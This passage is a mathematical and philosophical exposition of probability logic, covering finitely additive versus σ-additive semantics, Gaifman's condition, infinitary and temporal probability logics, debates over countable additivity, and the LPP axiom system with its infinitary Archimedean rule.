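| p₀∨p₁∨p₂ | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | false |
| ¬p₃ | all except 3 | 1 | true |
| p₁→p₂ | all except 1 | 1 | true |

Every sentence has the same probability in both models. In the original model some ticket wins at every world, while in the new one the probability that no ticket wins is 1. The models give different probabilities to the event that some ticket wins, but no single propositional sentence expresses that event.

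In the original model, σ-additivity fails on a decreasing sequence of events. Let Aₙ be the event that none of the tickets 0 to n wins. Each Aₙ has probability 1 in both models, so a σ-additive measure must give the intersection of all the Aₙ the limit of these probabilities, which is 1. Among the natural numbers the intersection is empty, since each number n lies outside Aₙ, but in V it contains the all-false valuation. More generally, if no event in a decreasing sequence V(α₀), V(α₁), … is empty, then by compactness some valuation belongs to all of them.

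### Infinite sets of formulas

The non-iterated logic therefore has the same satisfiable sets of formulas under both semantics. Suppose a set Γ of probability formulas has a finitely additive model M, and equip V with the measure from the extension theorem. Since V(α) has the same measure as [α], the formula P≥s α has the same truth value in both models. The same holds for all formulas built from these with ¬ and ∧, so the model on V satisfies Γ. Conversely, every σ-additive model is also finitely additive.

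The two semantics then also have the same consequence relation, because a formula A follows from Γ exactly when Γ together with ¬A has no model. So any proof system that is strongly complete for the finitely additive models is also strongly complete for the σ-additive ones. The argument does not cover nested operators, and with them an infinite set of formulas can have a finitely additive model but no σ-additive one.

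The construction needs a small change to handle bare sentences of the base logic. A bare sentence is true in a model only if it is true at every world, and only tautologies are true at every valuation, so we keep only the valuations that satisfy every sentence true throughout M. The three steps work as before, with these sentences as extra premises when we apply compactness. In the lottery, for instance, ¬(pᵢ∧pⱼ) is true at every world whenever i ≠ j, so the remaining valuations are one for each ticket, where only that ticket's pₙ is true, and the all-false valuation. The σ-additive model therefore consists of the original worlds and one added world, which has probability 1.

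The argument does not depend on the number of atomic propositions either. Compactness holds for propositional languages of any size, and Carathéodory's theorem holds for algebras of any size. *Measure and integration on Boolean algebras of regular open subsets* (2017) proves a more general result in a different way, for compact spaces in which sets that are both open and closed separate the points. V is one such space, and its sets of this kind are exactly the events V(α). A finitely additive probability on them determines an integral for every continuous function, because functions with finitely many values approximate continuous ones uniformly. The Riesz representation theorem then turns the integral into a unique σ-additive measure.

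Uncountable languages do differ in compactness. Ikodinović, Ognjanović and colleagues (2020) prove in *Completeness theorems for σ–additive probabilistic semantics* that non-iterated logics with uncountably many atomic propositions are not countably compact, so a set of formulas can have no model even though each of its countable subsets has one. One example is the set of formulas P>0 pᵢ for uncountably many indices i, together with P=0 (pᵢ∧pⱼ) for every pair of different indices.

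- A countable subset mentions only countably many atomic propositions. Give each of them a world of its own, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.
- In a model of the whole set, each pᵢ has probability greater than 1/k for some whole number k. There are uncountably many propositions and only countably many values of k, so some k serves for infinitely many of them. Any k of these propositions have probabilities that add up to more than 1, yet their overlaps have probability 0, which is impossible.

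The impossibility proof uses only finitely many events at a time, so the set has no finitely additive model either. The result of Ikodinović and colleagues is thus about compactness, and the two semantics still agree.

### Origins of the theorem

Later work on probability logic uses extension theorems that Horn and Tarski proved in *Measures in Boolean algebras* (1948). *Probability Logic* cites one of them as showing that a finitely additive measure on an algebra extends to a finitely additive measure on any larger algebra. Every set of lottery tickets can therefore have a probability, including the set of even-numbered tickets, which no sentence defines. The extension need not be unique. The set of even-numbered tickets can have any probability from 0 to 1, because any mixture of a free measure on the even numbers and one on the odd numbers gives 0 to every finite set.

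Łoś's paper on the axioms of probability followed in 1955. Georgescu (2001), in *Some Model Theory for Probability Structures*, later used Horn and Tarski's extension result to carry theorems of ordinary model theory over to Gaifman's probability structures. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, credits Gaifman, and then Scott and Krauss, with defining probabilistic consistency and consequence the way logicians define their deductive counterparts. Scott and Krauss also worked with an infinitary language, where Step 2 of the proof can fail because compactness fails when infinite disjunctions are allowed.

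Amer's *Extension of relatively σ-additive probabilities on Boolean algebras of logic* (1985) refutes a lemma in Scott and Krauss's *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas* (1967) by showing that some Boolean algebras of finitary logic have finitely additive probabilities that are not σ-additive. This doesn't contradict the extension theorem, because σ-additivity in an algebra of sentences, as in Doty's argument, concerns least upper bounds, while in V it concerns unions of sets of valuations.

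The lottery illustrates the difference. Let qₙ be the sentence pₙ∧¬p₀∧…∧¬pₙ₋₁, "pₙ is the first true proposition". These sentences are mutually exclusive and each has probability 0. Suppose they all entail γ, and that γ contains only propositions from p₀, …, p_N. If a valuation makes at least one of these propositions true, it makes one of q₀, …, q_N true, so γ is true. If it makes all of them false, changing p_{N+1} to true makes q_{N+1} true without affecting γ, so γ is again true. Hence γ is valid, and the least upper bound of the qₙ has probability 1 although their probabilities sum to 0. The union of the sets V(qₙ), by contrast, leaves out the all-false valuation and has measure 0, as σ-additivity requires.

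### How many worlds a model needs

The two semantics still differ in how large their models must be. The Löwenheim–Skolem number of a class of models is the least infinite size κ such that every satisfiable set of formulas has a model with at most κ worlds. In *Probability Logic*, Pourmahdian and Zoghifard prove that it is ℵ₀, the size of the natural numbers, for finitely additive models. For σ-additive models it is greater than ℵ₀ and at most 2^ℵ₀, the size of the set of real numbers. Their language allows nested operators, but the example that separates the two numbers does without them. It is the set

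Γ = { P≥1/2 ¬(pᵢ ↔ pⱼ) : i < j },

where i and j are natural numbers. In a model of Γ, any two atomic propositions have different truth values with probability at least 1/2.

Independent tosses of a fair coin give a σ-additive model. Its worlds are all the valuations, and pᵢ is true when toss i lands heads. Tosses i and j differ if they land heads–tails or tails–heads, each with probability 1/4.

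Every σ-additive model of Γ has uncountably many worlds. Suppose one had only countably many. We can assume that each world has a weight. If the σ-algebra is too coarse for that, its minimal non-empty members divide the worlds into countably many blocks, and we can move each block's weight to one of its worlds. By σ-additivity the weights sum to 1, so finitely many worlds w₁, …, w_N have a total weight greater than 1/2. Each atomic proposition has one of 2^N possible patterns of truth values at these N worlds, so among any 2^N + 1 atomic propositions, two share a pattern. These two agree on a set of weight greater than 1/2, so they differ with probability less than 1/2, which contradicts Γ.

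Γ does have a countable finitely additive model, which amounts to another infinite lottery. Let the worlds be the natural numbers, and let pᵢ be true at n if the binary digit of n that stands for 2ⁱ is 1. So p₀ is true at the odd numbers, and p₁ at the numbers that leave remainder 2 or 3 when divided by 4. The truth value of a sentence in p₀, …, p_{N−1} depends only on the remainder of n when divided by 2^N, so let its probability be the share of the 2^N remainders that make it true. For instance, p₀ and p₁ differ at the numbers with remainder 1 or 2 after division by 4, so they differ with probability 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 for every other pair, so this model satisfies Γ.

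This model's measure on the natural numbers is not σ-additive. For each n, the set of numbers that agree with n in the last n + 2 binary digits contains n and has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺². Together these sets cover the natural numbers, but their probabilities sum to only 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The extension theorem turns this model into the coin-tossing model, where each natural number corresponds to a valuation with finitely many true propositions, and the set of all these valuations has measure 0.

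Pourmahdian and Zoghifard use a general version of this construction to show that every satisfiable set has a countable finitely additive model. Since the language has only countably many formulas, we can choose one world for each formula that is true somewhere in the given model, and keep only those worlds and the one at which the set is true. We give each event, restricted to these worlds, its old probability. This is well defined because if two formulas have different events, one of the chosen worlds makes one formula true and the other false. The new probability is finitely additive, but it may not be countably additive, since infinitely many events may cover all the chosen worlds without covering all the original ones, as in the binary model.

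For σ-additive models of the non-iterated logic, the upper bound of 2^ℵ₀ follows from the extension theorem, since V has 2^ℵ₀ members. The conclusion of *Probability Logic* gives the Löwenheim–Skolem number as 2^ℵ₀, which is more than the stated theorem establishes. The conclusion and the theorem agree if the continuum hypothesis holds, because then no size lies between ℵ₀ and 2^ℵ₀. They also agree if we admit only models on analytic spaces, which include the usual spaces of real analysis, since every analytic space is either countable or has 2^ℵ₀ points.

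Without such an assumption, Γ alone cannot raise the lower bound to 2^ℵ₀. The standard axioms of set theory leave open whether some set S of fewer than 2^ℵ₀ valuations meets every set of positive coin-tossing measure. If such an S exists, we can restrict the coin-tossing model to S and keep each event's probability. This time the smaller model is still countably additive, because any countably many events that together cover S also cover all of V except a set of measure 0.

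## Must a disjunction of infinitely many improbable cases be improbable?

Finite additivity and σ-additivity agree on propositional logic partly because no propositional sentence states that some ticket in an infinite lottery wins. First-order languages have such a sentence. They apply predicates to individuals, so W(3) can mean "ticket 3 wins", and they have the quantifiers ∃x ("for some x") and ∀x ("for every x"). If every ticket has a name in the language, ∃x W(x) is true at a world exactly when one of W(0), W(1), W(2), … is. If each of these has probability 0, a σ-additive measure must give ∃x W(x) probability 0, but a finitely additive measure can give it any probability.

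### Gaifman's condition

Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, starts from a set of individuals that all have names. Every world contains the same individuals, and worlds differ only in which atomic sentences, such as W(3), are true. A probability function P on the sentences obeys the finitely additive laws and one more condition, which Scott and Krauss named after Gaifman:

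P(∃x φ(x)) is the least upper bound of the numbers P(φ(a₁) ∨ … ∨ φ(aₖ)) over all finite lists of names a₁, …, aₖ.

Equivalently, P(∀x φ(x)) is the greatest lower bound of the probabilities of finite conjunctions of instances. If the individuals are 0, 1, 2, …, both bounds are limits, and P(∃x φ(x)) is the limit of P(φ(0) ∨ … ∨ φ(n)) as n grows.

Gaifman's theorem is that a probability on the quantifier-free sentences has exactly one extension to all sentences that satisfies this condition. To see why there is at most one, take independent tosses of a fair coin, and let H(n) mean "toss n lands heads". The sentence ∀x∃y (y > x ∧ H(y)) means that infinitely many tosses land heads. We can compute its probability by removing the quantifiers one at a time:

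1. By the condition for ∀, it is the limit, as m grows, of the probability that there is a head after each of the tosses 0 to m − 1. This happens exactly when some toss from number m onwards lands heads.
2. By the condition for ∃, the probability of a head from number m onwards is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the n tosses starting at m lands heads. That probability is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the limit is 1 for every m.

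The sentence therefore has probability 1. Each further change from ∀ to ∃ or back adds another limit, so the probabilities of the quantifier-free sentences determine those of all other sentences.

For countably many individuals, Gaifman and Snir use the same tools as the extension theorem for propositional logic to prove that an extension exists. Compactness and Carathéodory's theorem give a σ-additive measure on the σ-algebra generated by the quantifier-free events. The event [∃x φ(x)] is the union of [φ(0)], [φ(1)], [φ(2)], …, so it belongs to this σ-algebra, and by induction so does the event of every sentence. σ-additivity then gives Gaifman's condition. Conversely, every probability that satisfies the condition comes from a σ-additive measure. When all worlds share the same countable set of named individuals, the condition is therefore σ-additivity for sentences.

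When the set of individuals is uncountable, a σ-additive measure can violate Gaifman's condition. Suppose a real number is drawn uniformly from [0,1], and let W(r) mean that r is the number drawn. The measure is σ-additive, and "some number is drawn" has probability 1. But every finite disjunction of instances of W(r) has probability 0, so Gaifman's condition fails.

An extension may also fail to exist when a term's reference varies from world to world. Let c stand for "the winning ticket", and suppose that each sentence c = n has probability 0. The sentence ∃x (x = c) is valid, so it must have probability 1, but Gaifman's condition gives it probability 0. Gaifman and Snir show that an extension exists exactly when, for each such term, the probability that its value is one of 0, …, n tends to 1 as n grows.

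### A winner without a name

With the predicate W in place of the term c, the fair lottery on the tickets 0, 1, 2, … does have an extension, but an odd one in which almost certainly no ticket wins. Every W(n) has probability 0, so by Gaifman's condition ∃x W(x) must also have probability 0. In the original lottery, some ticket wins at every world, so ∃x W(x) has probability 1. The original lottery's probabilities satisfy all the finitely additive laws but violate Gaifman's condition.

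A σ-additive measure can still reproduce the lottery's probabilities if models may contain individuals without names. Suppose the language has the names 0, 1, 2, …, the predicate W and equality. Let a model contain the usual tickets and one nameless ticket, with W true of the nameless ticket alone. Then every W(n) is false but ∃x W(x) is true. If this model has probability 1, every sentence φ has the same probability as in the lottery. To see why, let all the names in φ be among 0, …, N. At every world after N, the winner is one of the infinitely many tickets that φ does not name. The same holds in the new model, so it has the same structure as those worlds, apart from names that do not occur in φ. So φ is true in the new model exactly when it is true at all worlds after N, which is exactly when it has probability 1 in the lottery.

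First-order logic is compact when models may contain unnamed individuals, so every finitely additive probability on the sentences of a countable language comes from a σ-additive measure on models. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* proves this for higher-order logic, whose quantifiers also range over properties and functions. In this setting, Gaifman's condition holds exactly when the measure gives probability 1 to the "separating" models, which are roughly those where every true sentence ∃x φ(x) has a true instance φ(t) with a name t. The models where ∃x φ(x) is true but has no true instance have measure P(∃x φ(x)) minus the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer finite disjunctions of its instances. This difference is 0 exactly when the condition holds for φ. Since there are only countably many formulas φ, the exceptional models together have measure 0 if the condition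 holds for all of them.

Whether the two semantics differ depends on which worlds we allow. If worlds may have unnamed individuals, every satisfiable set of formulas about the probabilities of first-order sentences has a σ-additive model, as in the propositional case. If every individual must be one of 0, 1, 2, …, the set consisting of P=1 ∃x W(x) and P=0 W(n) for every n has a finitely additive model but no σ-additive one.

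Some languages also allow a quantifier in front of a probability operator. The formula ∀x P=0 W(x) ∧ P=1 ∃x W(x) then describes a lottery in which each ticket has probability 0 of winning, but the probability that some ticket wins is 1. With σ-additive measures, the formula is true for the uniform draw from [0,1] but has no model with countably many individuals. *Probabilistic Interval Temporal Logic and Duration Calculus with Infinite Intervals* (2007) discusses this kind of effect for a logic whose formulas are true or false over intervals of time. The logic uses finitely additive measures, and every consistent countably infinite set of its formulas has a model with countably many individuals. Requiring countable additivity would make more formulas true in all countable models. If every satisfiable set still had a countable model, a complete proof system would have to prove those formulas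 too. That condition can fail, as the lottery formula shows.

### Countable conjunctions

Another way to exclude the nameless winner is to allow infinitely long sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitary Logic* defines the languages L(κ,λ), which allow conjunctions and disjunctions of fewer than κ formulas and quantification over sequences of fewer than λ variables. In L(ω₁,ω), conjunctions and disjunctions can be countably infinite, but each quantifier binds only finitely many variables. Scott and Krauss's *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas* extends Gaifman's framework to this language.

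The infinite disjunction W(0) ∨ W(1) ∨ W(2) ∨ … is now a sentence. It has probability 1 in the lottery but is false in the model with the nameless winner, so that model no longer reproduces the lottery's probabilities. No other σ-additive measure does either, since the disjunction names the union of the events [W(n)], each of which has probability 0. σ-additivity has become a law about sentences:

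P(α₀ ∨ α₁ ∨ α₂ ∨ …) is the limit of P(α₀ ∨ … ∨ αₙ) as n grows.

If the language also has probability operators, we can write the law as formulas. Let A be the infinite conjunction of P≤r (α₀ ∨ … ∨ αₙ) for all n. Then A → P≤r (α₀ ∨ α₁ ∨ α₂ ∨ …) is true in every σ-additive model. The fair lottery makes this single formula false when r is 0 and αₙ is W(n). No finite formula of PL is true in every σ-additive model but false in a finitely additive one, because each satisfiable formula of PL has a finite model. Ikodinović, Ognjanović and colleagues prove strong completeness with respect to σ-additive models for countable fragments of such an infinitary logic.

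Infinitary sentences can also express much of ordinary probability theory. By the strong law of large numbers, the share of heads in independent fair tosses converges to 1/2 with probability 1. Convergence means that for every i there is a j such that, for every k, the share of heads after j + k tosses is within 1/i of 1/2. If a finite sentence expresses this condition for each i, j and k, then convergence is an infinite conjunction of infinite disjunctions of infinite conjunctions. Scott thought that L(ω₁,ω) is to first-order logic what σ-algebras are to algebras of sets. However, proofs in L(ω₁,ω) can be infinitely long, because one rule infers a conjunction from all of its infinitely many conjuncts. Compactness also fails. The disjunction W(0) ∨ W(1) ∨ … is inconsistent with the set of all sentences ¬W(n), but consistent with every finite subset of it.

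### Probabilities over time

A language can have finite formulas only and still refer to infinitely many cases. Linear temporal logic, which computer scientists use to specify how programs should behave, describes a path, an infinite sequence of moments at which atomic propositions are true or false. Its formulas add these operators to the propositional ones:

- ○α is true if α is true at the next moment.
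- αUβ, "α until β", is true if β is true now or at some later moment, and α is true at every moment before that.
- Fα, "eventually α", is true if α is true now or at some later moment.
- Gα, "always α", is true if α is true now and at every later moment.

Doder and Ognjanović, in *A Probabilistic Logic for Reasoning about Uncertain Temporal Information*, combine these formulas with linear inequalities between their probabilities. Their models are probability spaces in which each world is assigned a path. They argue that this logic needs σ-additive measures. For each n, let αUₙβ mean that β becomes true after at most n steps and α is true until then. This can be written using only ○ and the propositional connectives. The event [αUβ] is the union of the events [αUₙβ], so a single finite formula can express an infinite union of simpler events.

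Let p mean that a machine is working, and Gp that it always works. Under a finitely additive measure, the machine can be certain to work at each given moment and yet certain to break down eventually. To construct a model, let world n be a path on which the machine works until moment n and then fails for good, and spread the probability over the worlds as in the fair lottery. For each moment, the machine still works then at all but finitely many worlds, so the probability that it works is 1. But Gp is false at every world and so has probability 0. If the measure is σ-additive and p has probability 1 at each moment, Gp must also have probability 1, because [Gp] is the intersection of countably many events of probability 1.

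We can't repair this by adding a nameless moment, as we added a nameless ticket, because every moment of a path is finitely many steps from the start. The set consisting of P=0 Gp and the formulas that give probability 1 to p, ○p, ○○p and so on therefore has a finitely additive model but no σ-additive one, even though it has no nested probability operators. Each finite subset has a σ-additive model with just one path, on which the machine fails late enough to satisfy the subset.

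Doder and Ognjanović call finitely additive semantics "obviously not appropriate" for this logic. The example supports this for infinite sets of formulas. But the choice between finitely additive and σ-additive semantics doesn't affect whether a single formula is satisfiable, because every satisfiable formula has a finite model, as in PL. That model has one path for each combination of its temporal formulas that has positive probability.

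σ-additivity therefore affects what follows from infinitely many premises. Doder and Ognjanović add a rule that infers "αUβ has probability at most r" from the premises "αUₙβ has probability at most r" for all n. If the probability that the machine breaks down within n steps is 0 for every n, the rule gives probability 0 to its ever breaking down. The resulting system is strongly complete, which no system of finite proofs could be. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete, the same as for temporal logic without probabilities.

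Doder and Ognjanović (2024), in *Probabilistic temporal logic with countably additive semantics*, add products of probabilities, so that formulas can express conditional probabilities, and still decide satisfiability in polynomial space. They also prove decidability for a language that nests temporal and probability operators freely. A formula in this language can express, for example, that with probability at least a half, the chance of rain tomorrow will be less than 80%.

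### Should rational belief be countably additive?

Mathematicians can choose whichever semantics suits their purpose. Philosophers who regard probabilities as degrees of belief also ask whether it is irrational to give every ticket probability 0 while being sure that some ticket will win.

De Finetti thought that a disjunction of infinitely many improbable cases need not be improbable, and Howson sets out his argument. We can spread belief uniformly over finitely many tickets, and also over the points of an interval, so it would be strange if we could not do so over countably many tickets. A σ-additive lottery on 0, 1, 2, … has to be heavily biased, because its probabilities sum to 1 and so some finite set of tickets has at least 99% of the total. De Finetti objected that a purely formal axiom should not dictate such opinions. He was willing to assume countable additivity where it was useful,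 but rejected it as a general rule.

A Dutch book is a collection of bets, each acceptable to the bettor, that together guarantee a loss. Someone who gives each ticket probability 0 should be willing to give away a promise to pay $1 if that ticket wins. An opponent who collects a promise on every ticket is sure to receive $1. De Finetti replied that this argument assumes any combination of acceptable bets is acceptable, which is only approximately true because people dislike large risks. The assumption is safe enough for the finitely additive laws, which need at most three small bets, but extending it to infinitely many bets takes for granted what the argument is meant to prove. He therefore called beliefs coherent if no finite set of bets leads to a sure loss. By this standard the fair lottery is coherent, because any finite set of bets leaves out tickets that might win.

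Another objection is that the argument proves too much. If it works for countably many tickets, it seems to work for uncountably many too. It would then rule out the uniform distribution on [0,1], where every point has probability 0, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts. Easwaran, in *Why Countable Additivity?*, answers with a modification due to Brian Skyrms. Giving away a promise for nothing can only lose money, so we should assume only that the bettor accepts bets at prices strictly better than fair. The opponent can still buy the promise on ticket n for 1/3ⁿ⁺¹ dollars. The payments add up to 50 cents and the bettor must pay out $1, for a sure loss of 50 cents. This strategy fails with uncountably many tickets, because the sum of uncountably many positive payments is infinite.

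So limiting the Dutch book argument to countable collections is principled, but this doesn't answer de Finetti's objection. The opponent still needs infinitely many bets, and de Finetti never granted that infinitely many individually acceptable bets are acceptable together.

In a second argument, which involves no bets, Easwaran compares the fair lottery with one in which ticket n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Every ticket is more likely to win in the second lottery. Easwaran finds this absurd, since each lottery has exactly one winner, and a change that helps some ticket-holders must hurt others. The principle is that no probability function can make every member of a partition more likely than another probability function does. If the probabilities in a countable partition sum to 1 − ε, with ε > 0, then adding ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on to them gives a second probability function that violates the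 principle. No probability function can raise the probability of every member of an uncountable partition, because at most countably many members can have positive probability. The principle therefore supports countable additivity but nothing stronger.

However, the argument depends on the principle, which for finite partitions follows from the probabilities summing to 1. A defender of finite additivity denies that the probabilities must sum to 1 for infinite partitions, and can say that comparing tickets one by one doesn't settle how the lotteries compare as wholes.

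**Conglomerability.** Lester Dubins gave the most troubling example. A fair coin decides between lottery A, in which all tickets are equally likely, and lottery B, in which ticket n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. You learn only the winning number. Whatever it is, it had probability 0 under A and positive probability under B, so by Bayes's theorem the probability of A falls from 1/2 to 0. You therefore know before you learn the number that you will end up certain that lottery B took place.

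A probability function is conglomerable in a partition if, whenever the probabilities of an event given each member of the partition all lie in some interval, its unconditional probability lies in that interval too. σ-additive functions are conglomerable in every countable partition, since the unconditional probability is a weighted average of the conditional ones. Schervish and colleagues proved in 1984 that, under quite general conditions, a function that is only finitely additive and has infinitely many values fails to be conglomerable in some countable partition.

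De Finetti thought such surprises were normal when we pass from the finite to the infinite. For Dubins's example, he proposed betting on B if the number is at most some fixed i and on A otherwise. If A took place, the number exceeds i with probability 1, and if B did, it is at most i with probability 1 − 1/2ⁱ⁺¹. With i = 8, the bet wins with probability above 99.9%. But this strategy conflicts with the conditional probabilities, which favour B after every number. Howson concludes that the strategy, though sound, only hides an inconsistency between the prior and the conditional probabilities. However, Easwaran points out that requiring conglomerability for uncountable partitions leads to further problems, even for σ-additive functions.

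### Howson's weaker rule

Howson looks for a rule that forbids the fair lottery for a reason other than its consequences. If every premise of a valid argument has probability 1, the conclusion should too. Finite additivity guarantees this for first-order logic, because by compactness the conclusion follows from finitely many premises, but not for logics with infinitely long sentences. In the fair lottery, each sentence "ticket n does not win" has probability 1, but together they entail that no ticket wins, which has probability 0. Howson therefore proposes the C-minus rule, that a countable conjunction of propositions of probability 1 must itself have probability 1. It is the weakest rule that carries probability 1 from countably many premises to their consequences. The rule has to exempt uncountable conjunctions, since otherwise no continuous distribution would be possible.

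The rule also excludes Dubins's example. For each n, the proposition "it is not the case that lottery A took place and n won" has probability 1. Together these propositions entail that A did not take place, so under the rule A would need probability 0 from the start.

The rule is weaker than countable additivity and still allows some paradoxes. Suppose lottery A instead draws only odd numbers, all equally likely, and consider only events about the winning number. Every number now has a positive probability, because lottery B might have produced it. So the only event of probability 1 is the whole space, and the C-minus rule holds trivially. The probability of an odd number is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Suppose you then learn which of the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, … contains the winning number. Lottery A contributes nothing to the probability of a finite set, and lottery B makes the even member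 of each pair twice as likely as the odd one. So the probability of an odd number falls to 1/3, whichever pair you learn. As in Dubins's example, you know in advance which way your opinion will move. If such cases are irrational, Howson's rule is too weak to exclude them, and countable additivity is the natural remedy. Howson leaves open whether to adopt it.

Howson also questions whether we need a formal language for any of this. Howson's 2009 paper proposes to extend the work of Gaifman and of Scott and Krauss beyond formalised languages, even infinitary ones, to obtain a logic as expressive as modern probability theory. The later paper explains how a σ-algebra can serve as its own logic. Its members are the propositions, countable unions and intersections are infinite disjunctions and conjunctions, and B follows from A if A is a subset of B. A syntax adds nothing for this purpose, but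 it matters when we ask which propositions have finite descriptions or which consequences have proofs.

### Learning from infinitely many cases

Whatever its philosophical standing, σ-additivity supports strong theorems about learning. Gaifman and Snir consider someone who learns the truth values of the sentences φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … one after another, where any two worlds differ on at least one of them. They prove two results for probabilities that satisfy Gaifman's condition:

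- For every sentence ψ, the probability of ψ given the evidence so far tends to 1 if ψ is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of worlds of probability 0.
- If two people give probability 0 to the same events, then with probability 1 their opinions about all sentences come together uniformly as the evidence grows.

Without σ-additivity, a single observation can make the probability of A drop to 0 even when A is true, as in Dubins's example. The convergence theorems are also limited, since they do not specify how long convergence takes and the "probability 1" in them is the learner's own probability. Gaifman and Snir therefore call them an inner justification, which does not justify any particular starting opinion.

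Suppose we give probability 1/10 to the hypothesis ∀x H(x), that a coin lands heads on every toss, and 9/10 to the coin's being fair. After ten heads, the probability of the hypothesis is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/2¹⁰), or about 99%, and it tends to 1 if the heads continue. We violate Gaifman's condition if we move 1/10 from the fair coin to a model in which every toss with a name lands heads but a nameless one lands tails. No observation can distinguish this model from the hypothesis, so the probability of the hypothesis then never exceeds 1/2.

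To learn a universal hypothesis in the limit, we thus need Gaifman's condition and a positive starting probability. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* calls a probability "Cournot" if it is positive for every sentence that has a separating model. It proves that a probability can confirm all universal hypotheses with separating models exactly when it is Cournot and satisfies Gaifman's condition. To construct such a probability, we list the sentences that have a separating model as χ₁, χ₂, χ₃, …, choose one such model for each, and give the i-th model the weight 1/(i(i+1)), so that the weights sum to 1.

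We can't go further and require a positive probability for every satisfiable sentence. Suppose a language has just one name, a. The sentence "a is red, but something is not red" is satisfiable, but only in models with a nameless individual. Its one instance, "a is red, but a is not red", is a contradiction, so Gaifman's condition gives the sentence probability 0.

No computer could calculate the probability just constructed, and Gaifman and Snir prove that this is unavoidable for languages that include arithmetic. Their argument develops an idea of Hilary Putnam's. Given a computable probability P, we build a sequence of predictions about the tosses of a coin. At each step we predict the outcome that is less likely under P, given that all earlier predictions came true. Since a computer can only approximate the values of P, we may sometimes pick an outcome with probability slightly above 1/2,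 but we can keep it below, say, 0.6. The first n predictions then all come true with probability at most 0.6ⁿ. So the sentence "every prediction comes true" has probability 0 under P, and it stays at 0 however many predictions come true. Yet the sentence is consistent, and the predictions follow a computable rule.

If the language has no function symbols whose values vary between worlds, a more complex P can assign positive probability to every consistent sentence that consists of universal quantifiers followed by a quantifier-free formula. Its values are no longer computable, but a computer can approach them by making guesses and revising them.

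Even so, some consistent sentences have probability 0 under every probability that can be defined in arithmetic. One such sentence, S, expresses that, for every n, toss n in a sequence lands heads exactly when the n-th sentence of arithmetic is true. If S had positive probability under P, the n-th sentence would be true exactly when S and heads on toss n had positive joint probability. An arithmetical definition of P would then give an arithmetical definition of truth in arithmetic, which Tarski proved impossible.

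## Which axioms capture these logics, and why does one rule have infinitely many premises?

The truth definition for PL determines which probability formulas follow from which, but to derive them we need axioms and rules of inference. One system, with six kinds of axiom and three rules, derives every consequence of every set of formulas, including infinite sets. It can do so only because one of its rules has infinitely many premises.

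### The axioms and rules

The system belongs to the LPP family of probability logics over classical propositional logic, in which LPP₁ allows nested probability operators and LPP₂ does not. Kokkinis, Savić and Studer present the system compactly in *Justification Logics with Probability Operators*. In LPP₂, α and β are sentences of the base logic, and r and s are rational numbers from 0 to 1.

| Axiom | Formula | Condition |
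|---|---|---|
| Tautologies | every propositional tautology built from probability formulas | |
| Non-negativity | P≥0 α | |
| Strict ordering | P≤r α → P<s α | r < s |
| Weak ordering | P<s α → P≤s α | |
| Lower additivity | P≥r α ∧ P≥s β ∧ P≥1 ¬(α∧β) → P≥min(1, r+s) (α∨β) | |
| Upper additivity | P≤r α ∧ P<s β → P<r+s (α∨β) | r + s ≤ 1 |

The ordering axioms constrain the probabilities of α and ¬α together, because P≤r α abbreviates P≥1−r ¬α. Strict ordering means that if s is greater than r, ¬α cannot have probability at least 1 − r while α has probability at least s, so the probabilities of α and ¬α never add up to more than 1. Weak ordering means that if α has probability less than s, then ¬α has probability at least 1 − s, so the two never add up to less than 1. Upper additivity does not require α and β to exclude each other, because an overlap only lowers the probability of α∨β.

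The system has three rules:

- **Modus ponens:** from A and A → B, infer B.
- **Necessitation:** if α is a theorem of the base logic, then P≥1 α is a theorem.
- **Archimedean rule:** from A → P≥s−1/k α for every whole number k ≥ 1/s, infer A → P≥s α. Here s must be greater than 0.

The last rule is named after the Archimedean property of the real numbers: for every ε > 0, some positive whole number n satisfies 1/n < ε. This property makes the rule sound. Suppose A and all the premises are true in a model, but μ([α]) is less than s. Then some n satisfies 1/n < s − μ([α]), so μ([α]) is less than s − 1/n. This contradicts the premise for k = n.

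Many proofs do without the Archimedean rule. Take the earlier example in which p and p→q each have probability at least 0.7:

1. P≥0.7 p implies P≥0.7 ¬¬p, which is P≤0.3 ¬p.
2. Suppose P<0.4 q. Upper additivity then gives P<0.7 (¬p∨q).
3. Since p→q abbreviates ¬p∨q, this contradicts the premise P≥0.7 (p→q). Hence P≥0.4 q.

Step 1 needs a proof because P≥0.7 p and P≥0.7 ¬¬p are different formulas, and no axiom gives equivalent sentences the same probability. Kokkinis, Maksimović and colleagues prove it in *First Steps towards Probabilistic Justification Logic* using a contradiction ⊥. Lower additivity turns P≥s α into P≥s (α∨⊥), which is P≤1−s (¬α∧¬⊥) because α∨⊥ stands for ¬(¬α∧¬⊥). If ¬¬α had probability less than s, upper additivity would give (¬α∧¬⊥)∨¬¬α a probability less than 1. But that sentence is a tautology, so it has probability 1 by necessitation, and therefore P≥s ¬¬α holds.

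The same reasoning shows that if α→β is a theorem of the base logic, then P≥s α → P≥s β is a theorem too. Only necessitation refers to the base logic, so the system also works over justification logic.

Necessitation applies only to theorems, not premises. Suppose a language with nested operators let us infer P≥1 p from the premise p. The deduction theorem turns a proof of B from the premise A into a proof of A → B, so it would make p → P≥1 p a theorem. This formula is false wherever p is true but has probability less than 1. The restriction preserves the deduction theorem, which the completeness proof depends on.

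### Why finite proofs are not enough

Kokkinis, Ognjanović and Studer, in *Probabilistic Justification Logic*, show that their logic is not compact with a set much like the one discussed earlier:

T = {¬P=0 α} ∪ {P<1/n α : n = 1, 2, 3, …}

If α is an atomic proposition, every finite subset of T has a model with two worlds, but T has no model.

Compactness fails because probabilities must be real numbers. If they could also be infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every 1/n, then giving α an infinitesimal probability would satisfy all of T. The failure does not depend on additivity, so it occurs under both semantics.

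Because compactness fails, no sound system with finite proofs is strongly complete. A finite proof uses only finitely many members of T, and these members are jointly satisfiable, so a sound system cannot derive a contradiction from them.

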